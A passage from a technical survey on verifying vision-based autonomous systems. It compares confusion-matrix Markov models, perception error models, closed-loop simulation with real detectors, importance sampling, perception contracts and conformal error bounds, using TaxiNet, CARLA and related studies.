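This calculation is exact for a known sequence of conditions. If the order is unknown, the team use a bound instead. They look for a requirement on the starting probabilities that holds again after every possible scenario, provided the system has not failed, and under which no scenario fails with a probability above ε. The probability of failing within *k* scenarios, in any order, is then at most

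1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In the two-state example, each state's probability must be at most 0.7. The paper's ε = 0.15 is too low, because a system that starts in state 1 with probability 0.7 fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. With ε = 0.17, the bound for ten scenarios is 0.84, and the exact value from that start is 0.80.

The bound is looser when the conditions differ widely. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the team found ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.518 for two scenarios. When the aircraft is certain to start at the centre, pointing straight ahead, the published results imply a failure probability of about 0.51 for two dark scenarios, so the bound is nearly exact. For two bright scenarios, the bound is almost 60 times too high. After ten scenarios it reaches 0.97, which is too high to be useful. If the light is always bright and the start is favourable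 enough, ε can be as low as 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios is about 0.10.

The race car results are similar, with types of track segment as the conditions. If any segment may follow any other, the smallest workable ε is 0.74. Excluding left turns lowers it to 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.43 for four segments. The computed value for one such track, with two right turns separated by two straights, is 0.060. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight, and their "grain of salt" warning applies to these figures too. A developer can still see from the comparison between conditions that dark images and left turns need work.

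### What remains within a condition

Within each scenario, the model still draws a new estimate at every step. Watson and colleagues assume that the environment condition and the discrete state together determine the probability of every estimate. A dirty lens or a long skid mark can break this assumption even in bright light, because it affects many successive images in the same way. Conditions can change only at the end of a scenario, and the team leave gradual changes, such as nightfall, to future work.

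A perception model can include some of this persistence by remembering whether its last answer was wrong. Let *m* be the long-run error rate and ρ the correlation between errors in successive frames. After an error, the probability of another is *m* + ρ(1 − *m*). After a correct answer, it is *m*(1 − ρ). For *m* = 0.1, the two examples from the beginning of this section become:

| Correlation ρ | Five errors in a row | At least one error in five frames |
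|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between successive errors makes five errors in a row about 60 times as likely. The extra variable at most doubles the number of states, which a model checker can easily handle. The data are harder to obtain, because estimating ρ requires labelled images in the order the camera took them. None of the confusion-matrix models described so far comes with a measured value of ρ.

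Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, did estimate a model of this type from real data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 nuScenes scenes and counted how often each object went from detected to undetected and back. They counted separately for each zone around the car, 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and for four levels of visibility. Many combinations had few examples, so they smoothed the estimates between neighbouring zones. The labels are half a second apart, so the model cannot describe shorter runs of errors. The paper plots detection rates but does not list the transition probabilities, so readers cannot tell how persistent the errors were.

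They then simulated three driving situations 500 times each. With only a front camera, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and within a metre of a slower car ahead in 61.6%. With a laser scanner, it never came that close to either. These results do not isolate the effect of persistence, because they attribute the failures with the pedestrian to large errors in the camera's position estimates.

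### Causes that the model cannot observe

An error model that looks back only one frame is not enough if the cause of the errors lasts for the whole encounter. Suppose the detector never recognises 5% of obstacles and misses each of the others in 5.3% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The overall miss rate is 10%, and the correlation between successive frames is about 0.47. A one-frame model with these two values gives a probability of 0.00002 for 14 misses in a row. The true value is 0.05, about 2,000 times higher, because after several misses the obstacle is almost certainly one that the detector will never recognise.

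A hidden variable can represent a cause of error that persists across frames. Motro and Ghosh give each object a property called "detectable", which changes over time as its own Markov chain. The detector always misses an undetectable object. In a verification model, the variable is part of the true state and is hidden from the controller. An analyst can fix it for the whole encounter to represent a black car, or let it change slowly to represent passing shadows. Comparing errors several frames apart helps the analyst choose between a fixed and a changing variable. With one-step memory, the correlation between errors falls from ρ to ρ² to ρ³ as the gap between frames grows, but with a permanent cause it levels off above zero.

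Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, handle hidden causes without modelling them. Their robot uses a vision-language model to recognise unsafe areas, such as the floor around a warning sign, and they name correlation between successive observations as the main technical difficulty. They set aside part of the permitted risk for situations in which the model cannot detect the danger, and use a deliberately low detection probability for the rest.

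In the earlier example with error rates of 0.05 and 0.55, setting aside the difficult tenth of encounters uses up 0.1 of the permitted risk, and the probability of five misses in a row in the remaining encounters is negligible. The resulting upper bound of about 0.1 is safe but 20 times the true probability of 0.005. The method works best when the situations it sets aside are rare. It also depends on lowering the detection probability far enough, which Ravichandran and colleagues check by experiment.

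### Moving to a new environment

All these models describe conditions already recorded. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) ask whether an existing model still applies in a new environment. They start with an interval Markov decision process built from old data and use a model checker to find its lowest safety probability. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and estimate the chance that the error probabilities there lie within the old intervals.

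For each state, the calculation starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible set of probabilities that add up to one. At first all sets are equally likely. Adding the new counts concentrates the distribution around the observed shares, producing the posterior. The program then draws many sets from the posterior, and the fraction that fit inside the old intervals is the conformance confidence for that state.

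For the toy aircraft from earlier sections, the old interval for the probability of wrongly reporting "centre" at the edge was 0.127 to 0.292, based on 20 errors in 100 images. If 100 images from a new airport contain 22 errors, the conformance confidence is about 94%. With 40 errors, it falls to about 1%.

A model built from very little data can receive a high conformance confidence because wide intervals are easier to fit into, but wide intervals also lower the guaranteed safety probability. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their case studies.

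### Two case studies

In the first case study, a simulated agent moves across a 12-by-12 area towards a target. It knows its own position, but its estimate of the target's position contains random noise. It must come within 2 units of the target in 100 steps without touching two of the walls. The team divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a point near the target.

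They then added a constant offset to the estimates to create new environments, and collected 1,000 runs in each:

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.0000 |
| Offset of 2.70 | 17.6% | 0.0000 |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.0000 |

All ten shifted environments scored 0.0000, so the method separated them perfectly from the unchanged one. But the team left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not decide whether these counted as outside the model. Even in the mildest environment they tested, half the runs failed, which an operator would notice without any statistics. The experiment does not show whether the method can detect a smaller shift before it becomes dangerous.

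The guaranteed probability was also very sensitive to tile size, rising from 0.067 with tiles 0.8 units wide to 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide. For tiles 0.5 units wide, the paper gives 0.9998 in this comparison but 0.69 in the main results, apparently for the same requirement and confidence level, and does not explain the difference.

The second case study is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and the controller receives the exact speed. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile, the model guarantees that the car reaches the top within 200 steps with probability 0.9991. But this guarantee is for starts such as position 0.2 with a speed of 0.07 per step, from which the car needs only about four steps at that speed to reach the goal at 0.45. The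 paper gives no guarantee for starts at the bottom of the valley, where the car would depend on the network for much longer. The team tested conformance only on new images with the same amount of noise, so this camera-based study did not include a change of environment.

### Is the median good enough?

The method produces a confidence for every state. Peper and colleagues summarise these confidences by their median because they consider the minimum too sensitive to states with little new data. The median is reasonable for detecting a change that affects every state, like the constant offset in the first case study.

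The median confidence can miss a change that affects only some states. Suppose TaxiNet moves to an airport where it works as before near the centre line but fails at the far left and far right, which account for 6 of the 15 states. If the confidence is 0 in those six states and 0.9 in the other nine, the median is 0.9, although the aircraft is now much more likely to leave the taxiway.

Under the team's theorem for new environments, the new system is at least as safe as the model checker's lower limit, with confidence 1 − γ. The theorem requires the probabilities in all states to lie within the old intervals at once, and the median confidence across states is almost no guide to whether they do. Even the minimum overstates the joint confidence, because the posteriors for different states are independent and the individual values must be multiplied together. For fifteen states at 0.9 each,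 the product is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21.

In the first case study, the same calculation gives a very small product even though the environment had not changed. If the runs visited 100 tiles, at least 50 of them had a confidence no higher than the median, which was at most 0.78, so the product is below 0.78⁵⁰, or about 0.000004. The median can therefore signal large changes, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating on the states that matter most to the verification result, which would be a clear improvement. An analyst with plenty of labelled data from the new environment could also build a new model from it.

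Neither the median nor the product would detect a change in how errors follow one another, because the posterior uses only the counts for each state and treats every frame as an independent draw. If a detector missed 10% of frames at random in the old environment but missed one obstacle in ten in every frame in the new one, the counts would match and the model would pass, even though the probability of five misses in a row would have risen from 0.00001 to 0.1.

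## Checking the model against simulation of the real network

Running the real network in a closed loop can reveal changes in how errors follow one another. In-the-loop simulation does this in software, with rendered images in place of photographs. The share of runs that end in failure estimates the failure probability without relying on a confusion matrix, so an analyst can check the Markov chain against it.

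### How in-the-loop simulation works

1. Draw a starting state and a scene (lighting, weather, other objects) at random.
2. Render the camera image for the current true state.
3. Run the real network on the image to get an estimated state.
4. Let the controller choose an action from the estimate, and let the simulator's physics move the vehicle.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the vehicle breaks a safety requirement or the run ends.
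6. Repeat the whole procedure for many runs and count the failures.

The network always gives the same output for the same image, so repeated simulations of one fixed scene all give the same result, and any differences between runs have to come from changes in the scene. The estimate also applies only to the mix of scenes in step 1.

This procedure captures effects that the confusion matrix omits. Errors persist as they would in service, because successive images show the same black car or the same shadow. Error rates can vary between conditions that the error model would group into one bin. The network also receives the images that result from the controller's actions. If the controller drifts to the right, the network must classify views from the right, even if these were rare in the test set. Good control can also make errors harmless. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D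 Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a planner in a closed loop can compensate for an error by replanning, while a comparison of detections with labels includes no such feedback.

A recent example is the braking experiment in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026). A route follower steers the simulated car and sets its target speed without information about other road users. A separate controller brakes according to what a real detector, YOLOv8s, detects in the rendered camera images. The experiment covers 155 routes with three random seeds each and counts missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. Runs on the same route are not independent, so the analysis averages each route's results across seeds before comparing detectors. The paper describes the experiment as a study of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

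### What it costs

Simulating the real network requires rendering an image and running the network on it for every frame. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) estimate that this increases computation by an order of magnitude. The results also apply to only one controller. A different controller takes the vehicle to different places, so all the simulations have to be run again.

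Another problem is that a network may interpret rendered images better or worse than photographs. Piazzoni and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on one kind of image did not transfer well to the other. Training a second network on rendered images does not help much, because it may fail differently from the network in the real vehicle. Virtual worlds are also small. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* that the CARLA simulator originally had two towns with a total of 4.3 kilometres of road.

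For a safe system, the number of runs limits this check the most. The rule for errors that never occurred in testing also applies to whole runs. If none of *n* independent runs fails, the failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If one fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
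| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

An analyst has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the limit looks acceptable would make the stated confidence wrong.

Estimating a small probability takes many more runs than bounding it. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(*n*μ), where *n* is the number of runs and μ is the true failure probability. For μ = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 1%, Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that 10¹⁰ runs are needed.

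*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) reports that a simulator running a real laser-scan detector on a laptop processor took 1.64 seconds per frame. At that rate, a five-second braking run at ten frames per second would take 82 seconds, and 3 million such runs would take nearly eight years. Graphics processors and parallel machines would shorten this a great deal, but the runs would have to be repeated for the next version of the controller.

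### The comparison in CARLA

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their interval models against a real detector in CARLA. To build the models, they drove a car towards an obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away. The runs produced 181,000 images, or about ten per second.

The same detector then controlled the emergency brake in another 500 runs. The car started each run 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and it crashed in 330 runs. The estimated crash probability is therefore 0.66, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70, which puts the safety probability between about 0.30 and 0.38.

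Such a high crash rate makes this a good test of the models. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, all 500 runs would probably have ended safely, and nobody could have used them to distinguish a model that computed 1 in 10,000 from one that computed 1 in a million.

The plain confusion-matrix model, which uses a single probability for each bin, produced a range that did not contain the true safety probability at any bin width. The full method, which widens the confidence intervals to account for variation inside each bin, produced a range that contained it at every width.

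The second result is limited evidence for the widened model, because a range from 0 to 1 would also have passed. The model's usefulness depends on the widths of its ranges, which Cleaveland and colleagues plot but do not list. In their synthetic test, the ranges for wide bins were very broad.

### What could explain the gap

Variation inside the bins cannot fully explain the plain model's failure. In the synthetic test, where this variation was the main source of error, the plain model contained the true value once the bins were very narrow. In CARLA, it did not contain the true value even with narrow bins.

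Limited data probably played a small part. About 43,000 of the images come from the last 50 metres, or roughly 860 per metre. If the images were independent, that would be enough to estimate a detection rate near 0.5 in a one-metre bin to within about 0.03. But they come from only 500 approaches, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The remaining possible causes are features of the real detector that the synthetic one lacked. The real detector's errors can persist from frame to frame, whereas the synthetic detector made a new random draw for each frame. The real detector's input images also differed between the runs used to build the model and the test runs. The model's data came from a car moving steadily at 6 metres per second, while the test car started more than three times as fast and braked. Braking tips a car forward, which shifts the obstacle's position in the image and may change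 the detector's output. The published comparison does not separate these causes.

The theorem behind the widened intervals covers neither cause, because it assumes that the detection probability depends only on the car's state in the model. The intervals may still have been widened enough to account for both. That is encouraging for practice, but the widening could be too small for another detector with more persistent errors.

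For this one controller, the model saved no runs, because building it took 500 and so did testing the real detector directly. The runs used to build the model were also much longer. A braking run lasts roughly 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the direct test needed perhaps 12,500 to 25,000 images at the same frame rate, compared with 181,000 for the model. An engineer who wanted only this crash probability would have done better to measure it directly.

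The model starts to save simulation runs when the controller changes. Testing ten controllers directly would take 5,000 runs, while the 500 constant-speed runs could serve all ten because no controller influenced them. For the same reason, the images from those runs may not resemble what any of the controllers would encounter.

### Drawing the errors inside a simulator

A compromise is to keep the simulator and replace only the network. At each step, the simulator passes the true positions of all objects to a random component, which drops some objects, shifts others and passes the result to the real planning software. Researchers in automated driving call this component a perception error model. It does the same job as α, but the planner and the physics stay as detailed as the simulator allows, and the simulator doesn't have to render images. But the analyst loses the model checker's exact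 calculation and must again count failures over many runs.

Keeping the real planner can matter, because a chain built for a single obstacle would not capture how the planner reacts to a second one. Piazzoni and colleagues combined the jaywalking pedestrian and the slower car ahead from their earlier tests into a third situation. With only a camera, the self-driving car came within a metre of an obstacle in 59% of runs, compared with 99.2% for the pedestrian alone, because the slower car had made the planner reduce its speed.

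No close approaches occurred in the 500 runs with the laser-scan model, but by the rule above, this shows only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

Piazzoni and colleagues also say that for an error model to be valid, the vehicle must behave comparably with the model and with the real perception system. For a model fitted to real recordings, they say a proper check would need physical tests. They suggest comparing the size and distribution of the errors as an easier but less effective substitute. They did not compare how the vehicle drives with their own model and with the real network.

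### Five error models and a real perception system

Wong and colleagues had already studied that substitute, using recordings from a fleet of self-driving cars rather than rendered images. For each scene, they ran a real perception system that detects road users and predicts where they will go over the next three seconds. They then gave five error models the labelled positions and measured how closely each reproduced the system's output.

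The first model adds no errors. The second shifts every object by random amounts drawn from a bell curve and drops objects at the overall miss rate. The third does the same with shifts fitted to the recorded errors. The fourth is a small neural network that adjusts the errors to each object's size and movement. The fifth is a larger network that receives a plan view of the whole scene, including the map and the areas hidden behind other objects. Only this last model can add objects that do not exist.

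The test that matters here fed each model's output to a motion planner and compared the planned path with the one the planner chose from the real system's output. The team did this for 1,000 test recordings and two planners. For the more sophisticated planner, the results were:

| Error model | Difference in path after 3 s | Real collision cases reproduced | Collision cases compared with the real number |
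|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 9.5 cm | 58% | 0.7 times |
| Bell-curve shifts | 15.9 cm | 93% | 2.6 times |
| Fitted shifts | 18.0 cm | 94% | 3.7 times |
| Network for each object | 7.0 cm | 64% | 0.7 times |
| Network for the whole scene | 5.6 cm | 74% | 0.9 times |

The last column follows from two published measures: the share of real collision cases reproduced, and the overlap between the real and simulated cases. The overlap was 65% with the best model, 53% with no errors and 35% with bell-curve shifts.

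The fitted model's errors have roughly the right sizes and overall frequency, so it would do well in the easier check that Piazzoni and colleagues describe. Yet it made the planner collide in almost four times as many scenes as the real system did, and its paths were worse than those from assuming perfect perception. This is because the model spreads errors evenly over all objects, while real errors concentrate on distant, hidden or oddly moving ones, which the planner can often ignore. A single confusion matrix for all distances has the same fault.

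Even the best model reproduced only three quarters of the collisions seen in simulation with the real network, although its total number of collisions was within about 12% of the correct figure. Some of its collisions happened in the wrong scenes. This is tolerable for estimating a failure rate, but not for identifying which situations are dangerous.

The comparison is open-loop. The planner makes a plan for a recorded moment, but the car never carries it out, so errors cannot build up over a run.

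### The same detector, replaced in a closed loop

Sadeghi and colleagues compared their error models with the detectors themselves in closed-loop simulation. They trained both on data from the CARLA simulator, so they could run both there with the same planner and physics. Any difference in driving has to come from the error model.

Their first task was to brake for a parked car that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lane. With the real detector, the car braked as hard as it could, 13.5 seconds into the scenario. A neural network that predicts both missed detections and position errors reproduced the strength and the timing. Simpler models did not:

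| Perception | Hardest braking | Time | Average distance from the real detector's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 100% | 13.5 s | – |
| Neural error model | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.4 m |
| Missed detections only | 52% | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Position and speed errors only | 38% | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
| Perfect perception | 9% | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

Missed detections account for most of the effect, because they delay braking. Position and speed errors alone left the car driving almost as if its perception were perfect. A model can include the right type of error and still get its rate wrong. The model with only missed detections recognised 24% of the objects in the test data, while the detector recognised 48% and the neural model 53%.

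The second task was much larger, with urban and motorway driving, pedestrians and a stronger detector:

| | Real detector | Neural error model | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

The collision counts agree closely, and assuming perfect perception would have missed more than half of the collisions. But counts this small are uncertain. If the collisions are independent, counts of 60 and 63 are compatible with an error model that produces anywhere from 25% fewer collisions than the detector to 50% more.

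The other rows show a clearer mismatch. The error model cannot produce false alarms, while the real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle and left the planner stuck. The car therefore got further with the error model and had about 8% fewer collisions per completed route. The shorter median time suggests that the real detector's collisions also came closer together. Errors that persist across frames could explain this, since the error model draws each object's errors separately in every frame, but false alarms could too.

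Each frame took 0.087 seconds with the error model and 1.64 seconds with the real network, so the simulation ran about 19 times as fast. Most of the saving came from not running the detector on a CPU, so it would be smaller if the detector ran on a GPU.

*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) later extended the idea to traffic simulation. It presents MIDAR, which imitates a laser-scan detector using vehicle positions and simple visibility cues, and needs little enough computation to be used in simulations of whole traffic networks. Its output was close to the real detector's on both simulated and real data. The case studies again showed that simplified assumptions about perception can bias the results substantially.

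### Estimating very rare failures

A sampled error model reduces the compute needed for each run, but bounding a rate of 1 in a million still takes 3 million runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy reduce this number with importance sampling, which makes errors more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards.

In the earlier example of a crash after five independent misses, a miss rate of 10% gave a crash probability of 0.00001. If the simulator raises the miss rate to 50%, 1 run in 32 ends in a crash. Each of those runs would be (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032 times as likely at the true miss rate, so it counts as 0.00032 of a crash. The estimate is therefore 0.00032/32 = 0.00001, which matches the original probability.

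Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted an error model to a YOLOv3 detector, using 37,498 labelled objects from the real photographs in KITTI. They ran the error model in the CARLA simulator, where a car following another at 70 kilometres per hour has to detect it and brake when it stops. Ten thousand ordinary runs produced no crash. They then trained a small network, over ten rounds of 100 runs, to choose the distances at which to raise the miss rate. In a final 100 runs, 52 ended in a crash, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

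A poorly chosen miss rate can make such estimates badly wrong. The team also tried a 50% miss rate at every distance. Even more runs crashed, 77 in 100, but the estimated crash probability was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error of less than a fifth of that. The simulated crashes involved far more misses than necessary and were almost impossible at the true miss rate. The runs seldom included the likelier crashes that make up most of the risk. An analyst who had no better method for comparison could not have detected the problem from the estimate or its standard error.

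5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not credible as a crash probability for a real car either, because it too assumes independent errors. If the detector always missed just one car in a million, the true probability would be at least about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times higher. The 37,498 labelled objects are far too few to rule this out. Importance sampling is still useful for computing what an error model implies, but the result can be no better than the model. Innes and Ramamoorthy say their core assumption is that the error model is well calibrated, and they had no feasible way to check the estimate against the real detector.

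### A validation procedure

These comparisons suggest a way to test a perception model before relying on it. The analyst should first compute and record the failure probability, or its range, for a stated controller, run length and mix of starting conditions. The analyst should then run the real network in the loop, on routes and scenes that were not used to build the model. Splitting the frames of one run between building and testing would not give an independent test, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

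The test conditions should be hard enough to cause many failures. If the failure rate is near 0.3, 500 simulation runs can estimate it to within about 0.04, but if it is 1 in 1,000, they will probably show no failures. Higher speeds, shorter distances or poorer light can raise the rate. If the model passes under these harder conditions, there is some reason to trust it in milder ones, though this is still an extrapolation.

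The next step is to compare the model's range for the safety probability with the interval estimated from simulation. Suppose the simulation gives an interval of 0.30 to 0.38, as in the CARLA test. A model range of 0.25 to 0.45 would agree with it, and a range of 0.45 to 0.55 would not. A range of 0.35 to 0.45 would be inconclusive, and more runs would be needed. The report should give the width of the model's range alongside the result, since a very wide range would agree with almost any simulation.

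A matching failure rate can hide two mistakes that cancel out, so the analyst should also compare the lengths of error runs. If errors are independent and the miss rate is 10%, only one run of misses in ten continues beyond its first frame. Out of 1,000 separate runs of misses, the expected numbers are:

| Length of run | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 between frames |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 frames | 100 | 550 |
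| At least 3 frames | 10 | 303 |
| At least 5 frames | 0.1 | 92 |

Comparing the lengths of runs of misses needs very little data. Among 20 runs, independent errors would produce about 2 that last longer than one frame, and a correlation of 0.5 would produce about 11, so an analyst can detect persistence long before there are enough failures to compare. When the miss rate changes with distance, the fair comparison is to feed the recorded true states through the perception model, draw its errors many times, and compare their run lengths with those of the network.

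If the failure rates differ, a third set of runs, with the same simulator and controller but with errors drawn from the perception model instead of the network, helps to locate the cause. If the failure rate in these runs matches the real network's but not the Markov chain's, the discrepancy comes from the chain's simplified motion, and the analyst should use narrower bins for the dynamics or a shorter time step. If it matches the chain's but not the network's, the discrepancy comes from the perception model. In the CARLA comparison, 500 such runs would have shown which of the two caused the plain model's failure.

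If the perception model is at fault, the analyst can usually identify the repair from the recorded frames. If the error rates differ from those in the original confusion matrix for the same bin, the closed loop leads to different images from those in the original test data. The analyst can then collect test data from closed-loop runs or add the missing variable, such as speed or light, to the state. If the rates agree but the runs of errors are too long, the model needs either errors that depend on the previous error or a hidden cause that lasts for the whole encounter. If the rates and run lengths both agree, the error rate may vary within the bins at the distances where the system decides whether to brake, which calls for narrower bins there or wider intervals. False alarms need a separate count because several of the error models above cannot produce them.

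The checks above test the model against rendered images. The analyst can test whether it also holds for photographs by repeating the comparison of error rates and run lengths on labelled video from a real vehicle. On such video, the conformance test of Peper and colleagues covers the error rates but not the run lengths. Checking the closed loop requires driving on a test track.

After the analyst repairs the error model, the validation has to use new runs. The old runs helped shape the model, so comparing the model with them again would mostly measure how well the analyst had fitted it to those runs.

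## When to bound the errors instead of assigning probabilities

Much of the effort in validating a perception model goes into checking how often errors occur and how they follow one another. An engineer can avoid both checks by setting an error limit for each region of the state space, then proving that the system is safe whenever the network stays within those limits. The proof covers every sequence of permitted errors, regardless of its probability.

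### A car in a lane

Suppose a car must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. At each step it moves back towards the centre by half its estimated distance from it. If the car is really at *x* metres and the estimate is wrong by *v* metres, its next position is

*x′* = *x* − (*x* + *v*)/2 = *x*/2 − *v*/2.

If the car starts in the lane and the error never exceeds 2 metres, the next position is at most 2/2 + 2/2 = 2 metres from the centre. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves the lane. This makes the lane an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. The bound holds even if errors persist. If the network is always wrong by 1.9 metres in the same direction, the car ends up driving 1.9 metres off centre, which is still in its lane.

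Now suppose the estimates are exact except for one image in 1,000, where the estimate is off by 3 metres, always in the same direction. This error exceeds the limit, so the proof no longer applies. But one such error moves a centred car only 1.5 metres, and the car leaves the lane only after two in a row. The probability of two in a row within 100 steps is about 0.0001 if the errors are independent, and about 0.025 if errors in successive frames have a correlation of 0.5.

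Bounding the classifier's errors lets an engineer check whether any permitted sequence of errors can cause a failure, whereas assigning probabilities to the errors lets the engineer calculate how often failures happen if the errors follow those probabilities.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a condition on the true state and the estimate. As long as it holds, the system stays inside its invariant. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, computed an early version for a simulated electric car that follows a lane using a network called LaneNet. They divided the car's positions and headings into regions and treated each region as follows:

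1. Run the network on labelled images and fit a linear formula to its average estimate, which captures any systematic bias.
2. Use an optimiser to find the estimate closest to that average that would make the car leave the invariant.
3. Set the limit just inside that distance.
4. Count the share of test images whose estimates fall within the limit.

The first three steps make the model safe by construction. The team confirmed this by running the program checker CBMC on C code for the controller and the car's motion. Even with 160 regions, computing the limits took under 25 minutes.

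The fourth step measures the share of the real network's estimates that fall within the limits. The team call this share "precision", which is unrelated to the classifier measure of the same name. They used at least 300 images per region, so with 90% confidence the true share in a region is at most 0.062 below the measured one. A region where every tested estimate fell within the limit could therefore still have 6% of its estimates outside it. Making the same statement for all 160 regions at once would widen the margin to 0.11. An earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), reports shares above 90% for several of the smallest regions, and higher shares when the test images came only from two-lane roads.

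Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this share as a probability that the car is safe. The test images cover each region evenly, while a real car spends more time in some states than in others. An estimate outside the limit may also do no harm.

The share was lowest near the lane centre, where the car is safest. The invariant required that the car's distance and heading error never increase, and a perfectly centred car can meet this only with a perfect estimate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) solved this by applying the requirement only when the car is far enough from the centre.

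The safety theorem has three conditions. The controller must preserve the invariant when perception is perfect, the environment model must cover everything the real environment can do, and the network must meet the contract in every state the system can reach. Engineers can prove the controller condition with standard tools, but they can only test the network condition because nobody can specify which images belong to which state.

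The contract makes each test more informative because it has to preserve the invariant at every speed and on every road surface in the environment model. A test drive on a dry road therefore also checks whether the same estimates would have been safe on a wet one.

Contracts can also handle systems with many continuous variables, whereas a confusion matrix with ten bins for each of 12 variables would have a trillion rows. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied contracts to flight control systems with 6 and 12 dimensions and identified conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe.

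A vehicle in service cannot check its perception contract directly because its true state is unknown. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore starts from the estimate instead of the true state, and assigns each estimate a range of possible errors that the controller can allow for.

### The weakest assumption on the network

In their assumption-generation study, Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the requirement on the network without using images. Their algorithm combines the controller and the dynamics, assumes the network can report anything in any state, and works backwards from the failures. It marks every state from which the system fails before the network can report again, then forbids each report that leads to a marked state.

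The weakest assumption is a condition on the network such that the system is safe if and only if the network satisfies it. Engineers can compute it before training a network and use it as a specification. For TaxiNet with 101 position bins, computing it took 82 seconds.

In the version with three position bins, an aircraft on the right and pointing right must turn left immediately. Three of the nine possible reports make the controller turn it left: "centre, pointing right", "right, straight ahead" and "right, pointing right". The first two are wrong, but the requirement permits them because they cause the correct action.

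The published error rates show how often TaxiNet meets this requirement. If position and heading errors are independent, the probability of a permitted report is

0.398 × 0.516 + 0.602 × 0.377 + 0.602 × 0.516 ≈ 0.74.

TaxiNet therefore breaks the requirement on about 26% of such images, so the safety proof does not apply to it. Watson and colleagues say the main weakness of contract-based methods is that they cannot quantify safety when the network does not meet the contract.

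Păsăreanu and colleagues went back to a confusion matrix to compute the probability that TaxiNet would break a stricter assumption, which refers only to the estimates. This probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

Whether a network satisfies this stricter assumption depends heavily on the dynamics. A network that ignored the camera and always reported "centre, straight ahead" would satisfy it, because the modelled aircraft starts on the centre line and has no wind or uneven steering to push it off.

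### Error bounds that hold with a chosen probability

A finite test cannot rule out errors larger than those it observed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses error bounds that hold over a whole run with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Conformal prediction sets such a limit from data. The engineer records the largest error in each of *N* runs and sorts these values from smallest to largest. The limit is the value at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 1,426th value. A new run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its largest error exceeds the limit with probability at most α.

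Geng and colleagues compute a separate limit for each region of the state space, based on the largest error that each run produced there. They divide α among the regions so that the chance of exceeding any of the limits is still at most α. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries and can also choose how to divide α. The limits are computed from a separate set of runs, because reusing the runs that shaped the regions would make the limits too low.

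Reachability analysis then computes, for each time step, a set containing every state the system could be in if the errors stay within their limits. Suppose the car in the lane starts within 0.1 metres of the centre and its error is at most 0.2 metres. The car is within 0.15 metres of the centre after one step, within 0.175 after two, and never more than 0.2 metres from it. If the error limits hold with 95% probability, this conclusion also holds with 95% probability.

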